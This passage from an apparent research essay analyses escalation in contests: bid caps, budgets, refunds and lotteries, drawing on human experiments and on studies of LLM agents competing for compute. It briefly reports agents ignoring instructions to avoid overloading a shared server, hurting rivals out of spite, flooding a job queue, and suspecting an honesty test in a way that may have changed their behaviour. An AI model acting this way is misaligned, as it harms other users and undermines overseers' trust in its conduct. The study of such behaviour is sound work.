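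| Task | Close to the deadline | More time left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

In the first two tasks, urgent agents bid two to three times as much as the others. In the third, they bid less than a third as much. Kumar and colleagues interpret the reversal as agents learning to recognise when they could no longer finish. The fourth task fits this interpretation less well, because urgent agents bid about as much as everyone else and far more than they had before.

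The clearest evidence against escalation comes from agents that stopped bidding. One bid nothing for a turn it didn't have time to use, explaining that "a window my clock cannot absorb is a void slot". It had already put time and credits into its task, and someone trying to justify that investment might have paid for one more turn. The agent correctly ignored these sunk costs and considered only what the turn could still achieve.

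This is less impressive because the rules did not allow an agent to ask for more time than it had left, so an agent with no time left could not make a normal request. Several GLM-5.3 agents in that position also suspected that their honesty was being tested, and may have behaved better because of it. Their choices still differ from those of the search agents that Xiao and Yu tested, which sometimes kept pursuing a dead end when better options were available.

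Some agents made the opposite error and demanded to go first because their deadline had already passed, even though they could not finish from any place in the queue. Kumar and colleagues found this argument in 8% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 6% with gpt-oss-120b and none with Opus 5. They call it "sunk-cost urgency", though the agents were appealing to lost time and not necessarily trying to recover what they had spent.

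### A richer agent

In another variation, one agent had 500 credits more than the others. In a dollar auction, perfectly rational bidders who know each other's budgets would let the richer one win for almost nothing. Agents in SCARCE had to keep their remaining credits private, so the richer agent could not count on its rivals to give way. The table shows how often the richer agent won first place in the rounds it entered.

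| Credits the rich agent had left | GLM-5.3: average bid | GLM-5.3: won first place | GPT-5.6 Luna: average bid | GPT-5.6 Luna: won first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | 472 | 45% | 1,136 | 84% |
| One-third to two-thirds | 239 | 25% | 300 | 33% |
| Less than one-third | 81 | 11% | 176 | 53% |

The rich GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily to win early turns, which left it too few credits to protect later ones. By the time its credits ran low, it was winning first place 11% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected for each of five equal agents.

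GPT-5.6 Luna's rich agent did better. Its average opening bid was 1,136 credits, and no rival had more than 1,000. It paid over 100 credits more than it needed to be sure of winning, but it may not have known this. Kumar and colleagues call its advantage durable and write that the agent rarely ran low, but by their own counts it had less than a third of its credits left in 17 of its 64 rounds. A single win at its usual opening price would have left it that low. The middle row for this model is based on only three rounds.

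When budgets were unequal, the average bid rose from the first task to the last for both models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a rich rival makes the other agents more aggressive. This is plausible, because an agent that keeps losing with bids of 400 has a reason to try 600. But the average also includes the rich agent's own bids, which may account for some of the rise.

SCARCE can't establish that any agent spent more credits on a turn than the turn was worth, because the experiment did not measure a turn's value in credits. Kumar and colleagues also have not shown whether the agents' arrangements improved the work as a whole. To save money, they ran most of the variations on only two models. Such studies are expensive. According to *Worse Together*, one pass through its 74 scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

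### Cheap hours on a graphics processor

Huang and colleagues studied a contest over graphics processors in which agents could not raise their bids but could team up. Three agents, A, B and C, queued for one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 an hour, and the next 24 cost $150.

Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price. Completing that stage earned the agent $500. The second stage cost $120 in the cheap period and $600 afterwards, so an agent that missed the cheap period could not afford to finish.

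An agent that had just completed a stage could "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front of the queue and the guarantor to the back. A guarantee was free in one version and cost $80 in the other. It helped the agent that gave it only if another agent returned the favour.

When guarantees were free, A and C tended to help each other and B never finished. Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, but working through the schedule suggests a different interpretation.

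| | Nobody uses a guarantee | A and C guarantee each other |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | A, stage 1 (6 hours) | A, stage 1 (6 hours) |
| Second turn | B, stage 1 (6 hours) | C, stage 1 (6 hours) |
| Third turn | C, stage 1 (6 hours) | A, stage 2 (4 hours) |
| Rest of the cheap period | 2 hours, too short for any stage | C, stage 2 (4 hours) |
| Jobs finished | None | Two |

Each job takes ten hours, so no schedule could finish more than two in the cheap period. The alliance was unfair to B, but it achieved the highest possible output. If the agents had kept to the queue, all three would have failed.

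The $80 fee ended the alliance. C still helped A to finish, but A had nothing to gain by paying to help C again, and C completed only its first stage. B could not afford to start at the higher price. Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee, but according to their account of the schedule, the fee also reduced finished jobs from two to one.

The agents' stated reasons are more relevant to escalation than the final schedules. In four of six trials, A used a guarantee after its first stage, always for C. Sometimes it said that it was creating an ally. At other times it calculated that its own profit would be the same either way and chose the guarantee to disrupt its competitors. Even a very small spite coefficient would produce this second choice, since the bidder is otherwise indifferent. Six trials are too few to estimate how common such reasoning is, and the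 reported counts don't quite fit together, because A helped C in only four trials but C is said to have returned the favour, or helped B instead, in all six.

### Asking for more than the machine can give

Huang and colleagues also tested a contest in which requests were free but too many of them destroyed part of the prize. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing per round, and each could ask for between 2 and 8. If the total *X* was above 20, an agent that had asked for *x* received only

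*x* × (20/*X*)².

If everyone asks for 4, everyone gets 4. If everyone asks for 8, the requests total 40 and everyone gets 2, so half the server's capacity is lost. The table shows what you would receive in four cases.

| | You ask for 4 | You ask for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The other four ask for 4 each | 4 | 5.6 |
| The other four ask for 8 each | 1.2 | 2 |

Asking for 8 is better for you in both rows, and it is your best choice whatever the others ask for. A larger request gets you more as long as it doesn't exceed the others' combined total, and your four rivals must ask for at least 8 between them. Perfect reasoners who cared only about their own share would therefore all ask for 8 and lose half of the capacity, even though none of them had misjudged the others.

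Huang and colleagues tested whether changing the agents' instructions would help. They told some agents to put their own results first, some to put avoiding an overload first, and some to pursue both goals without a ranking. The last two groups wasted less than the first, but no group avoided overloads completely over five rounds, even though every agent saw the totals after each round. Some agents refused to cut their requests and relied on the others to do it. This was sound reasoning for agents told to put their own results first, but agents told to put avoiding an overload first were not following their instructions, and they could have prevented one by requesting 4 each.

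## Bid caps and budgets

Huang and colleagues told some of their agents to avoid overloading a shared server, but the agents overloaded it anyway. The server's owner could have prevented this by lowering the maximum request from 8 units to 4. A bid cap, which forbids bids above a set amount, offers similar protection because it limits bids however badly the bidders reason. However, a cap does not always reduce total spending.

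### What a cap does between equals

Suppose the auctioneer in a dollar auction caps bids at 60 for a prize worth 100, and bidders may raise by as much as they like. The first bidder should open at 60. Nobody can go higher, so the opener wins and gains 40. A lower opening bid would be risky because the rival could jump to 60 and win. If two less careful bidders escalate in steps of 5, the winner still gains at least 40 and the other bidder loses at most 55.

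Those two bidders can still pay 115 between them, so a cap below the prize's value prevents bids above that value but not joint overspending. If bids rise in steps of 5, a cap of 50 prevents both, because the two payments total at most 95.

A lower cap can also make the winner pay more. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If the cap is also 100, an opening bid of 5 is enough to win. A rival would have to bid 100 to be sure of winning, which would gain nothing, and the opener could answer any smaller bid by raising to 100. If the cap is 95, the opener has to bid 95, because a rival could otherwise bid 95 and gain 5. Few real bidders would work this out, so the better argument for a low cap is that it limits how much a bidder can lose by mistake.

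In a sealed all-pay auction between two bidders for a prize worth 100, a cap of 40 makes both bid 40, and a coin toss decides the winner. Each pays 40 for an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average, while any lower bid would lose. Total spending is 80, compared with an average of 100 without the cap.

The cap has this effect only if it is below half the prize's value. With a cap of 60, there is an equilibrium in which each bidder bids 60 with probability 80% and otherwise picks a bid at random between 0 and 20. The bids still total 100 on average, but the chance of joint overspending rises from 50% to 64%.

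A spending cap in a war of attrition acts as a time limit, with a coin toss if both players are still in at the end. If the limit comes when each has spent 40, both stay until then and spend 80 in total. In a lottery contest where each player spends 25 in equilibrium, a cap of 40 has no effect, while a cap of 20 reduces total spending from 50 to 40.

### When a cap raises spending

Caps can have the opposite effect when one bidder values the prize more than the other. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) analyses a sealed all-pay auction of this kind between lobbyists. The table applies the paper's formulas to a prize worth 100 to the stronger bidder and 50 to the weaker one.

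| Cap | Stronger bidder's average bid | Weaker bidder's average bid | Total | Stronger bidder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 40 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

Without a cap, the stronger bidder can always bid 50, which the weaker bidder will never exceed. The weaker bidder therefore cannot expect a profit and bids nothing half the time, so the stronger bidder can win with fairly low bids. A cap of 24 removes the stronger bidder's advantage. The weaker bidder can now get an even chance of a prize worth 50 by spending 24, for an average profit of 1, and the stronger bidder has to match that bid. Total spending rises by more than a quarter, and only a cap below 18.75 would reduce it.

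The cap also adds to the loss from spending by more often giving the prize to the bidder who values it less. Without a cap, the prize is worth 87.5 points on average to the winner. If the bids are pure waste, 50 points are left after spending. With a cap of 24, the prize is worth 75 points on average to the winner, and only 27 are left. A cap of 15 reduces spending but leaves the bidders with 45 points in total, still less than without a cap. Together, they gain only if the cap is below 12.5.

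With more bidders, the owner is more likely to choose a bad cap. Suppose five agents each value the prize at about 100. With a cap of 40, Che and Gale's analysis has an equilibrium in which two agents bid the cap and the others stay out, for a total of 80. A third bidder would pay 40 for a one-in-three chance worth only about 33. If the owner lowers the cap to 24, four agents can bid it profitably and the total rises to 96. Below 20, all five bid, and each further cut reduces the total.

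Che and Gale add that a cap may also raise spending in a war of attrition in which one side would otherwise give up immediately. This can happen even when the players are equally matched. Without a limit, a player who is sure that the rival will hold out should leave at once, and neither spends anything. If the contest instead ends at 40 and a coin toss decides the winner, the same player gains 10 on average by staying. Leaving at once is then no longer an equilibrium, and the two players spend 80 in total.

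Lottery contests are less vulnerable because the stronger player cannot shut out the weaker one as completely. For values of 100 and 50, a formula in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives equilibrium bids of 22.2 and 11.1. A cap of 15 lowers the stronger player's bid to that level and leads the weaker player to raise its bid to 12.4. The total falls from 33.3 to 27.4.

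Whether a cap raises spending also depends on how the owner enforces it. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied caps that bidders can exceed at an extra cost and concluded that these reduce spending. In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) describe the result as no effect. They find that a cap enforced by fines is neutral, but that one enforced by a non-monetary penalty, such as jail, can still raise spending if the bidders' costs differed to begin with. Software can refuse a bid above the limit, so the owner of a shared computer has more reason to worry about a cap raising spending than a government that can only fine lobbyists afterwards.

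An owner may have to choose a cap before knowing the bidders' values. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* proves that a lower cap then always reduces expected total spending, even though it raises spending in some cases. It recommends a cap of zero to a government that does not know the values. In the example with values of 100 and 50, a cap of zero amounts to drawing lots, which leaves 75 points on average, compared with 50 without a cap. That comparison assumes that bids are wasted. If the owner can use what the bidders pay, drawing lots is worse, because the prize is worth an average of 75 points to the winner, compared with 87.5 in an uncapped auction.

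### Caps in experiments with people

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested Che and Gale's prediction with 240 participants in Bonn. In each round, two people made sealed all-pay bids for a prize worth 180 to one and 60 to the other. They played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles halfway through. The table shows averages from the last 10 rounds in each role, for groups in which a coin toss settled ties. The cap of 200 was too high to affect equilibrium play.

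| Cap | Stronger bidder | Weaker bidder | Actual total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.3 | 12.4 | 45.7 | 40 |
| 53 | 35.2 | 17.5 | 52.8 | 40 |
| 29 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 58 |

The strict cap led the weaker bidders to bid more, as Che and Gale predicted, but the stronger bidders cut their bids by about as much, so total spending hardly changed. The predicted total of 58 was the most that two people could spend under that cap, so any mistake could only lower the total. The main mistake was that weaker bidders bid nothing about a fifth of the time, although bidding the cap would have earned them slightly more on average.

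The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a cap raises spending, but the cap of 29 didn't reduce spending either. Under that cap, a pair of bidders earned 92 per round, compared with about 108 without an effective cap, because the prize went more often to the bidder who valued it less.

The tie-breaking rule matters because caps produce many ties. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also tried a cap of 53 with every tie going to the weaker bidder. Total spending averaged 58.2, significantly more in pairwise tests than the 45.7 without an effective cap. In Otsubo's experiment on election spending (*Do campaign spending limits diminish competition?*, 2013), ties went to the incumbent instead. Tighter limits then made the incumbent more secure, as theory predicts, because a challenger who can only match the incumbent's spending loses.

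Evidence from real elections points the other way. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017) studied a Brazilian reform that limited spending in mayoral elections. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to be re-elected. This fits the idea that a cap makes weaker contestants competitive. But if a queue breaks ties in favour of the agent that already holds the machine, it is closer to Otsubo's experiment, and a cap could protect that agent.

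### Models that choose their own bets

No published experiment seems to have varied a bid cap between language models in an all-pay contest. The nearest evidence comes from a gambling experiment in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025). Six models played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues use "addiction" to describe a pattern of choices and do not suggest that a model craves anything.

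The six models, all from 2024 or 2025, were the open models Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, plus Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Across 32 prompts, each model played 1,600 games with fixed bets and 1,600 in which it chose its bets. With fixed bets, the models' bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1%. When they chose their bets, the rates ranged from 5.4% for Gemma to 72.3% for LLaMA.

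The models also chased their losses. When they could choose how much to bet, the share of their remaining balance that they bet rose by 58% on average after a loss. With fixed $10 bets, it rose by 10%, but only because $10 was a larger share of a smaller balance.

In this first comparison, models that could choose their bets could also bet more, so Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by giving three of the models the same maximum bet under both rules. Under the fixed rule, every bet was that maximum. The table shows the average bankruptcy rate.

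| Maximum bet | Fixed bets | Chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

At every maximum bet, models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the size of their bets than when it was fixed, even though they often bet far less than the maximum. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes refused to play when the bet was fixed. When the only possible bet was $70, GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in 36% of games and never bet again after losing the first. But Gemini played every game under both rules at that maximum, and it went bankrupt in 62% of games with chosen bets and 20% with fixed ones.

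The column for chosen bets also shows that a cap may have to be low to limit bankruptcies. A maximum bet of $10, a tenth of the starting money, kept bankruptcies to 10%, while a maximum of $30 allowed four times as many. These games used a prompt with five additions, including instructions to set a target and maximise the reward. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum.

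A further test with LLaMA suggests why choosing was dangerous.

| Rule | Bankruptcies | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| The model chooses one amount up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| The model chooses each time, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The model chooses each time, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

LLaMA went bankrupt most often under the two rules with the smallest average bets, because it kept playing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to choose again after a loss. Their second task supports this view less. When the models chose among investments that all lost money on average, the maximum amount influenced bankruptcy most, and freedom to invest less mostly made the games longer. With fixed investments, raising the maximum from $10 to $70 increased the bankruptcy rate from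 5.8% to 46.5%.

A slot machine shows more clearly than a contest whether a model keeps betting at a loss, because the odds never change and there is no rival who might be about to quit, so the model cannot be misjudging an opponent. A model that knows the odds and wants the most money on average should not bet at all. A quarter of the prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning. When the models received those prompts and could choose how much to bet, GPT-4o-mini still went bankrupt in 25% of games and LLaMA in 79%.

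The same simplicity limits what these games can show about a dollar auction. A raise in the auction can make a rival give up, so a bidder who has fallen behind may be right to raise. A gambler doesn't have this reason to bet more after a loss, because a larger bet at a slot machine doesn't improve the chance of winning. A game against chance also can't show whether a model would punish a rival, give way to a stubborn one or agree to a truce.

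### Three kinds of limit

LLaMA could lose all its money with bets of about $31 because each bet was a new payment. In a dollar auction, a new bid replaces the bidder's previous one, so a cap of 60 on each bid also caps each bidder's total loss at 60. In a penny auction, the payments add up, as do the requests in a queue that agents can flood. A limit on the size of each request would not have helped in Anthropic's job-queue test, where the problem was the number of requests.

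It therefore matters whether a limit applies to one bid, to one contest or to many contests.

| Limit | Who would usually set it | Whether rivals know it | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per bid | The owner of the shared system | Yes, if the owner announces it | Many small payments for one prize |
| Budget per contest | Each agent's operator | Usually not | Losses in one contest after another |
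| Budget over many contests | The operator, or whoever issues the credits | Perhaps the starting amount, but seldom what is left | Spending everything on one prize |

Suppose two agents will compete for ten prizes, each worth 100, and each agent has 300 points in total. In a dollar auction, they could spend a combined 595 points on the first prize and have almost nothing left for the other nine. A budget of 30 points per contest allows the same total spending but limits how much they can lose in each contest. If unspent points carry over, the single budget has the advantage of giving an agent a reason to save, provided it understands that a point spent now can't help win a later prize.

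People seem to spend more freely from a single large budget. In a 2011 experiment by Price and Sheremeta, people fought harder when they received the money for 20 contests at the start than when they received a smaller amount before each one (cited in Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019, *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*). The richer GLM-5.3 agent in SCARCE similarly overspent on early turns.

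Baik and colleagues' experiment shows that a budget can affect bids even when it is well above the equilibrium bid. Groups of three played 25 rounds of a lottery contest for a prize of 180, in which the equilibrium bid was 40 per player. Participants kept whatever they didn't spend.

| Budget per round | Average bid | Average total for three players |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 139 |
| 180 | 70 | 209 |
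| 540 | 46 | 138 |

Only the groups with the middle budget spent more in total than the prize was worth. Cutting the budget to 90 reduced bids by a third, although players could still afford the equilibrium bid. The drop in bids at 540 is more surprising. Baik and colleagues suggest that people who already have plenty of money care less about winning more. When they gave another group a budget of 180 and a separate payment of 360 that it couldn't bid, the average bid was again about 47, which supports this explanation. An agent whose unspent credits expire has no such reason to bid less, so giving it a very large budget would be a poor way to reduce its bids.

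A cap that everyone knows can also make private budgets less important. In the earlier dollar auction with hidden budgets, bidders with 195 and 250 points together paid 395 for a prize worth 100 because one of them was wrong about the other. With an announced cap of 60, the first bidder could open at 60 and win without knowing the rival's budget.

Operators have less reason to announce the limits they set for their own agents. Maynard Smith argued that contestants in a war of attrition do better to keep their limits secret. But in a dollar auction between perfect reasoners, the richer side would want its budget known, because a poorer rival would then stay out. Its own claim to be rich would not convince anyone, but the owner of the system could publish each agent's balance.

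The owner also has to decide whether the cap applies to each agent or to each operator. Díaz-García and colleagues model a coordinator who enters several agents in one lottery contest and steers them by telling each what the prize is worth. If the cap is 20 per agent, an operator with three agents can spend 60. A cap per operator prevents this, provided the owner can tell which agents have the same operator.

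Limits that depend on the agent's own restraint are less reliable. When Lee and colleagues told models to set their own targets for the investment task, the models raised a stated target during play in 25% to 37% of games, and prompts of this kind nearly doubled bankruptcies. Those targets were for winnings, but an agent might revise a spending limit just as easily. Telling the models that every bet lost money on average, and that stopping at once was best, worked much better. In slot-machine games where the models chose bets of up to $70, it reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. Software that refused further bets after a loss of, say, $30 would have prevented the remaining bankruptcies.

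## Concession, refunds and agreements

Caps and budgets force bidders to stop. Bidders may also stop by choice, if quitting costs them less or if they can make a deal that both sides have reason to keep. The simplest way to make quitting cheaper is to give the loser some of the money back.

### The refund ceiling

In a dollar auction for a prize worth *V*, let the loser recover a share *r* of their last bid. A bidder who wins at price *b* ends with *V* − *b*, and one who loses at that price ends with −(1 − *r*)*b*. Winning is better only if

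*b* < *V*/*r*.

For a prize of 100 points and a refund of 80%, the ceiling on bids is 125. With a full refund, the ceiling is 100 and only the winner pays, as in an ordinary auction. Without a refund there is no ceiling, because winning with any bid leaves you 100 points better off than losing with the same bid.

A refund also changes the odds that a bidder needs at lower prices. If a last raise adds 10 points and takes your bid to *b*, it breaks even when the rival quits with probability

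10(1 − *r*)/(100 − *rb*).

| Your bid after the raise | No refund | 50% refund | 80% refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 60 | 10% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 110 | 10% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 120 | 10% | 12.5% | 50% |

Any partial refund makes raising more attractive when bids are below the value of the prize and less attractive when they are above it. In Ferraz and Houf's live auction, a refund would probably have led the cautious majority to bid more but restrained the few pairs that regularly passed 100. But higher bids matter less when the loser gets most of the money back. With an 80% refund and bids 5 points apart, the two bidders' combined payments first exceed 100 at a closing price of 85, compared with 55 without a refund.

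The ceiling also gives the auction a last move, which Shubik's version lacks. A bidder at 115 who faces 120 loses 23 by conceding and 25 by raising to 125 and winning, so nobody should raise to 125, and a bid of 120 wins. A bid of 115 is then pointless, because the rival will answer with 120. By the same backward reasoning, 110 wins, and so does every other multiple of 10 down to 10, so perfect reasoners would not escalate.

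Few people would work backward from 120, but a bidder at 115 doesn't need to, because conceding is better there even if the rival is certain to quit. Misjudging the rival therefore no longer matters, but other motives still do. If winning is worth an extra 25 points to a bidder, that bidder's ceiling is about 156.

Somebody also has to provide the refund. An auctioneer can collect less, but nobody can return computing time that two agents have used up fighting. The machine's owner can only compensate the loser with something else, such as credits or a later turn.

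### What refunds do to total spending

Economists have studied refunds mostly in lottery contests. *Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) shows that total spending after the refund is highest when the winner is refunded and lowest when the loser is. Refunding the loser can still increase what contestants spend before the refund. In *Optimal reimbursement schemes in contests* (Chowdhury, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), two equal players compete for a prize worth *V*, and each recovers a share *r* of their spending if they lose. In equilibrium each spends *V*/(4 − *r*), which rises with *r*.

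| Refund, for a prize of 100 | Each player spends | Total before refund | Total after refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% to the loser | 31.3 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 100% to the loser | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 100% to the winner | 100 | 200 | 100 |

If bids are credits, the last column matters, and refunding the loser helps. The same refund increases waste when contestants use up real resources, in which case the second-to-last column matters. In Anthropic's flooded job queue, for instance, compensating the losers would have given the agents a reason to send even more requests.

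Chowdhury and colleagues also find the ceiling *V*/*r* in lottery contests, but with an 80% refund it is 125, four times what equal players spend, so it would stop only very large mistakes.

If the winner, rather than the owner, refunds the loser, spending instead stays at 25 each, whatever share is refunded. For any pair of bids, each agent's expected refund from losing equals its expected payment from winning, so the two cancel out. Such a rule reduces the loser's loss without encouraging anyone to spend more.

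Refunds paid by the owner also have the drawback of attracting contestants. Suppose each agent must spend 5 points on preparation, which nobody refunds. In a lottery contest for 100 points, at most four agents can enter profitably without refunds, but ten can if losers get a full refund. The four would spend a total of 75 points on bids, while the ten would spend 474, and the owner would refund nine of the ten bids.

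In sealed auctions, the effect on payments is milder. In *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, Kang and Unwin (2020) analyse bidders who have private information about the prize and lose only a fraction of an unsuccessful bid. Under their assumptions, average payments never exceed those of the full all-pay auction. If two bidders' values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a bidder with a value of 50 bids 12.5 without a refund, 20.8 with an 80% refund and 25 with a full one. This bidder's average payment is 12.5 in all three cases, but the payment after a loss is 12.5 in the first, about 4 in the second and nothing in the third.

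An owner might also charge an entrance fee to discourage frivolous bids. Kang and Unwin show that a fee everyone pays leaves bids unchanged if nobody gets it back, but a fee returned to the winner raises bids as a larger prize would. In the same example, a returnable fee of 10 raises the bid of a bidder with a value of 50 from 12.5 to 17.5.

### Leaving early

Experiments of this kind have long let participants leave. In one experiment in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps* (Rubin, Brockner and colleagues, 1980), participants paid for every tick of a counter in the hope of an eventual cash award, and could quit at any time. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players could also stop the clock whenever they liked, and they stopped sooner than theory predicts. But a player who quits after paying for 50 ticks gets none of that money back.

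A refund that expires would give bidders a stronger reason to leave early. For example, a bidder who concedes with a bid below 50 might recover 80% of it, while one who concedes later recovers nothing. If you have bid 45 and your rival 50, you lose 9 points by conceding now. If you raise to 55, you either win and gain 45 or lose all 55, so raising is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 46% likely to quit. Without the refund, that threshold would be 10%.

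Once two bidders have both gone past 50, this exit option has expired and they are back in the ordinary dollar auction, where a one-in-ten chance again justifies each raise. An expiring refund would therefore work best with a cap on bids not far above the point where the refund ends.

### Taking turns and splitting the prize

Rivals who expect to meet again can take turns. Suppose you and a rival alternate, each winning at a price of 5. If you bid 10 on the rival's turn and the rival gives up, you gain 90. Assume that this ends the truce for good and that later fights leave you both with nothing on average. Waiting for your turn is then better as long as the chance of another contest after each one is above about 60%.

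Taking turns thus depends on agents expecting to meet again and remembering what happened before. In SCARCE, the GLM-5.3 agents stopped exchanging favours when they could no longer recall earlier rounds. Turn-taking can also break down when agents know which round is the last. The agent whose turn it isn't gains nothing by holding back in that round, and a rival who foresees this may break the truce a round earlier.

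Bidders can agree to split the prize at any stage, even if they will never compete again. In the equilibrium where the bidder behind quits 10% of the time, leading is worth 10 points from then on and trailing is worth nothing. If the trailing bidder conceded at once, the leader would get the whole 100. However high the bids have gone, the leader could therefore give the rival any amount less than 90 points to leave, and both would gain.

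One side has to act first, which lets the other break the agreement. A leader who has won can refuse to pay, and a rival who has taken the money can keep bidding. The experiment in *Why Can't We Be Friends?* has this problem because one player offers a side payment to avoid a conflict, and the other decides at the same moment whether to accept it and whether to fight. On a shared computer, the owner's software could solve the problem by holding the payment until the rival has conceded.

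### Drawing lots

When a prize cannot be split and the rivals may never meet again, they can still toss a coin for it. In a lottery contest for 100 points, two equal players each expect to gain 25 by fighting and 50 from the toss.

A much stronger player has less reason to accept an agreement. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this with 180 people who competed in lottery contests for a prize of 100. Each point the stronger player spent counted 1.5 or 4 times as much as the weaker player's. In some sessions, both players could first agree to a binding coin toss.

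| Stronger player's advantage | Stronger player's expected gain from fighting | Pairs that fought despite the toss | Points left after spending, without the toss | Points left after spending, with the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 36 | 40% | 44.9 | 75.8 |
| 4 to 1 | 64 | 63% | 54.8 | 76.1 |

In theory, nearly equal players should never have fought, and very unequal players always should have. The results were less extreme, and the toss saved a lot in both groups. It was usually the stronger player who refused the toss.

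The coin could also be weighted. At 4 to 1, the stronger player expects 64 points from fighting and the weaker player 4, so any coin that gives the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning would leave both better off than fighting. But the players would have to agree on how strong each of them is, and a weak player has a reason to exaggerate.

The toss in that experiment was binding. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) made it non-binding, so the loser could ignore the result and fight for an expected 25 points. The same two people met for 30 rounds. In one version they always saw the toss, in another they saw it only if both chose to, and in a third both also had to give up 5 points to see it.

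| | Everyone sees the toss | Optional and free | Optional, at 5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that saw the toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers of the toss who accepted it | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without a conflict | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Standard theory predicts that no loser will accept the result of the toss, but most losers did, perhaps because they wanted their rival to do the same next time. Those who had paid for the toss kept to the result more often, and Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that paying signals a willingness to cooperate. However, so few pairs paid that the fee led to more conflict overall. An owner who can enforce the result doesn't need this signal and should impose the toss without a fee.

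For software agents, a draw may need only a number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two simulated servers, one with room for six jobs per round and the other with room for two. In one test, the nine remaining agents all saw the same evidence that the larger server was working again. In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew how recovery worked, all nine sent their jobs to the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server went unused. Any one agent could have ensured its own success by choosing the smaller one.

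Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. When each agent in a group had a different number, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than when all had the same one. Copies of a model can evidently use an arbitrary label to behave differently from one another. These agents faced no penalty for failed requests and could not escalate, so the experiment does not show whether agents could also use numbers to decide who should concede.

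### Asking a human to decide

In many of the truces Anthropic observed, agents asked for a human to choose between their conflicting orders. Unlike a coin toss, a human decision can take account of facts such as which program the company needs. The decision holds if that person has authority over every agent involved and if the agents stop competing while they wait. Otherwise, the agent that asks first gives its rivals time to take over.

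Agents also lose points while they wait for a decision. If each of two equal agents expects a 50% chance of a favourable decision, asking is worth 50 points minus the points lost to the delay. In a lottery contest, where fighting is worth 25 points, asking is better unless each agent loses more than 25 points to the delay. In a war of attrition with a known prize, where fighting is worth nothing on average, each could lose up to 50 points to the delay before asking became worse than fighting. An agent that expects to win easily has less reason to ask, just as the stronger players had less reason to toss a coin.

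### Messages and calming instructions

All these agreements are easier to reach if the rivals can talk. The best evidence on whether talking restrains language models comes from a simulated conflict in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best if it attacked a peaceful rival, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

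| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, without messages | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there were exactly 10 periods | 100% |

The messages themselves can't explain most of the improvement, because it arose before any agent had read one. Nearly all attacks came in the first period, and agents could read each other's messages only in later ones. First-period attacks ended 51 of the games without messages and 33 of the games with them. Perhaps the agents expected cooperation because they knew they would be able to talk, or the instructions about messages suggested it.

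The improvement also came entirely from a drop in mutual attacks, from 27 games to 7. One-sided attacks rose from 25 games to 27, so an agent that held back could still be attacked by its rival.

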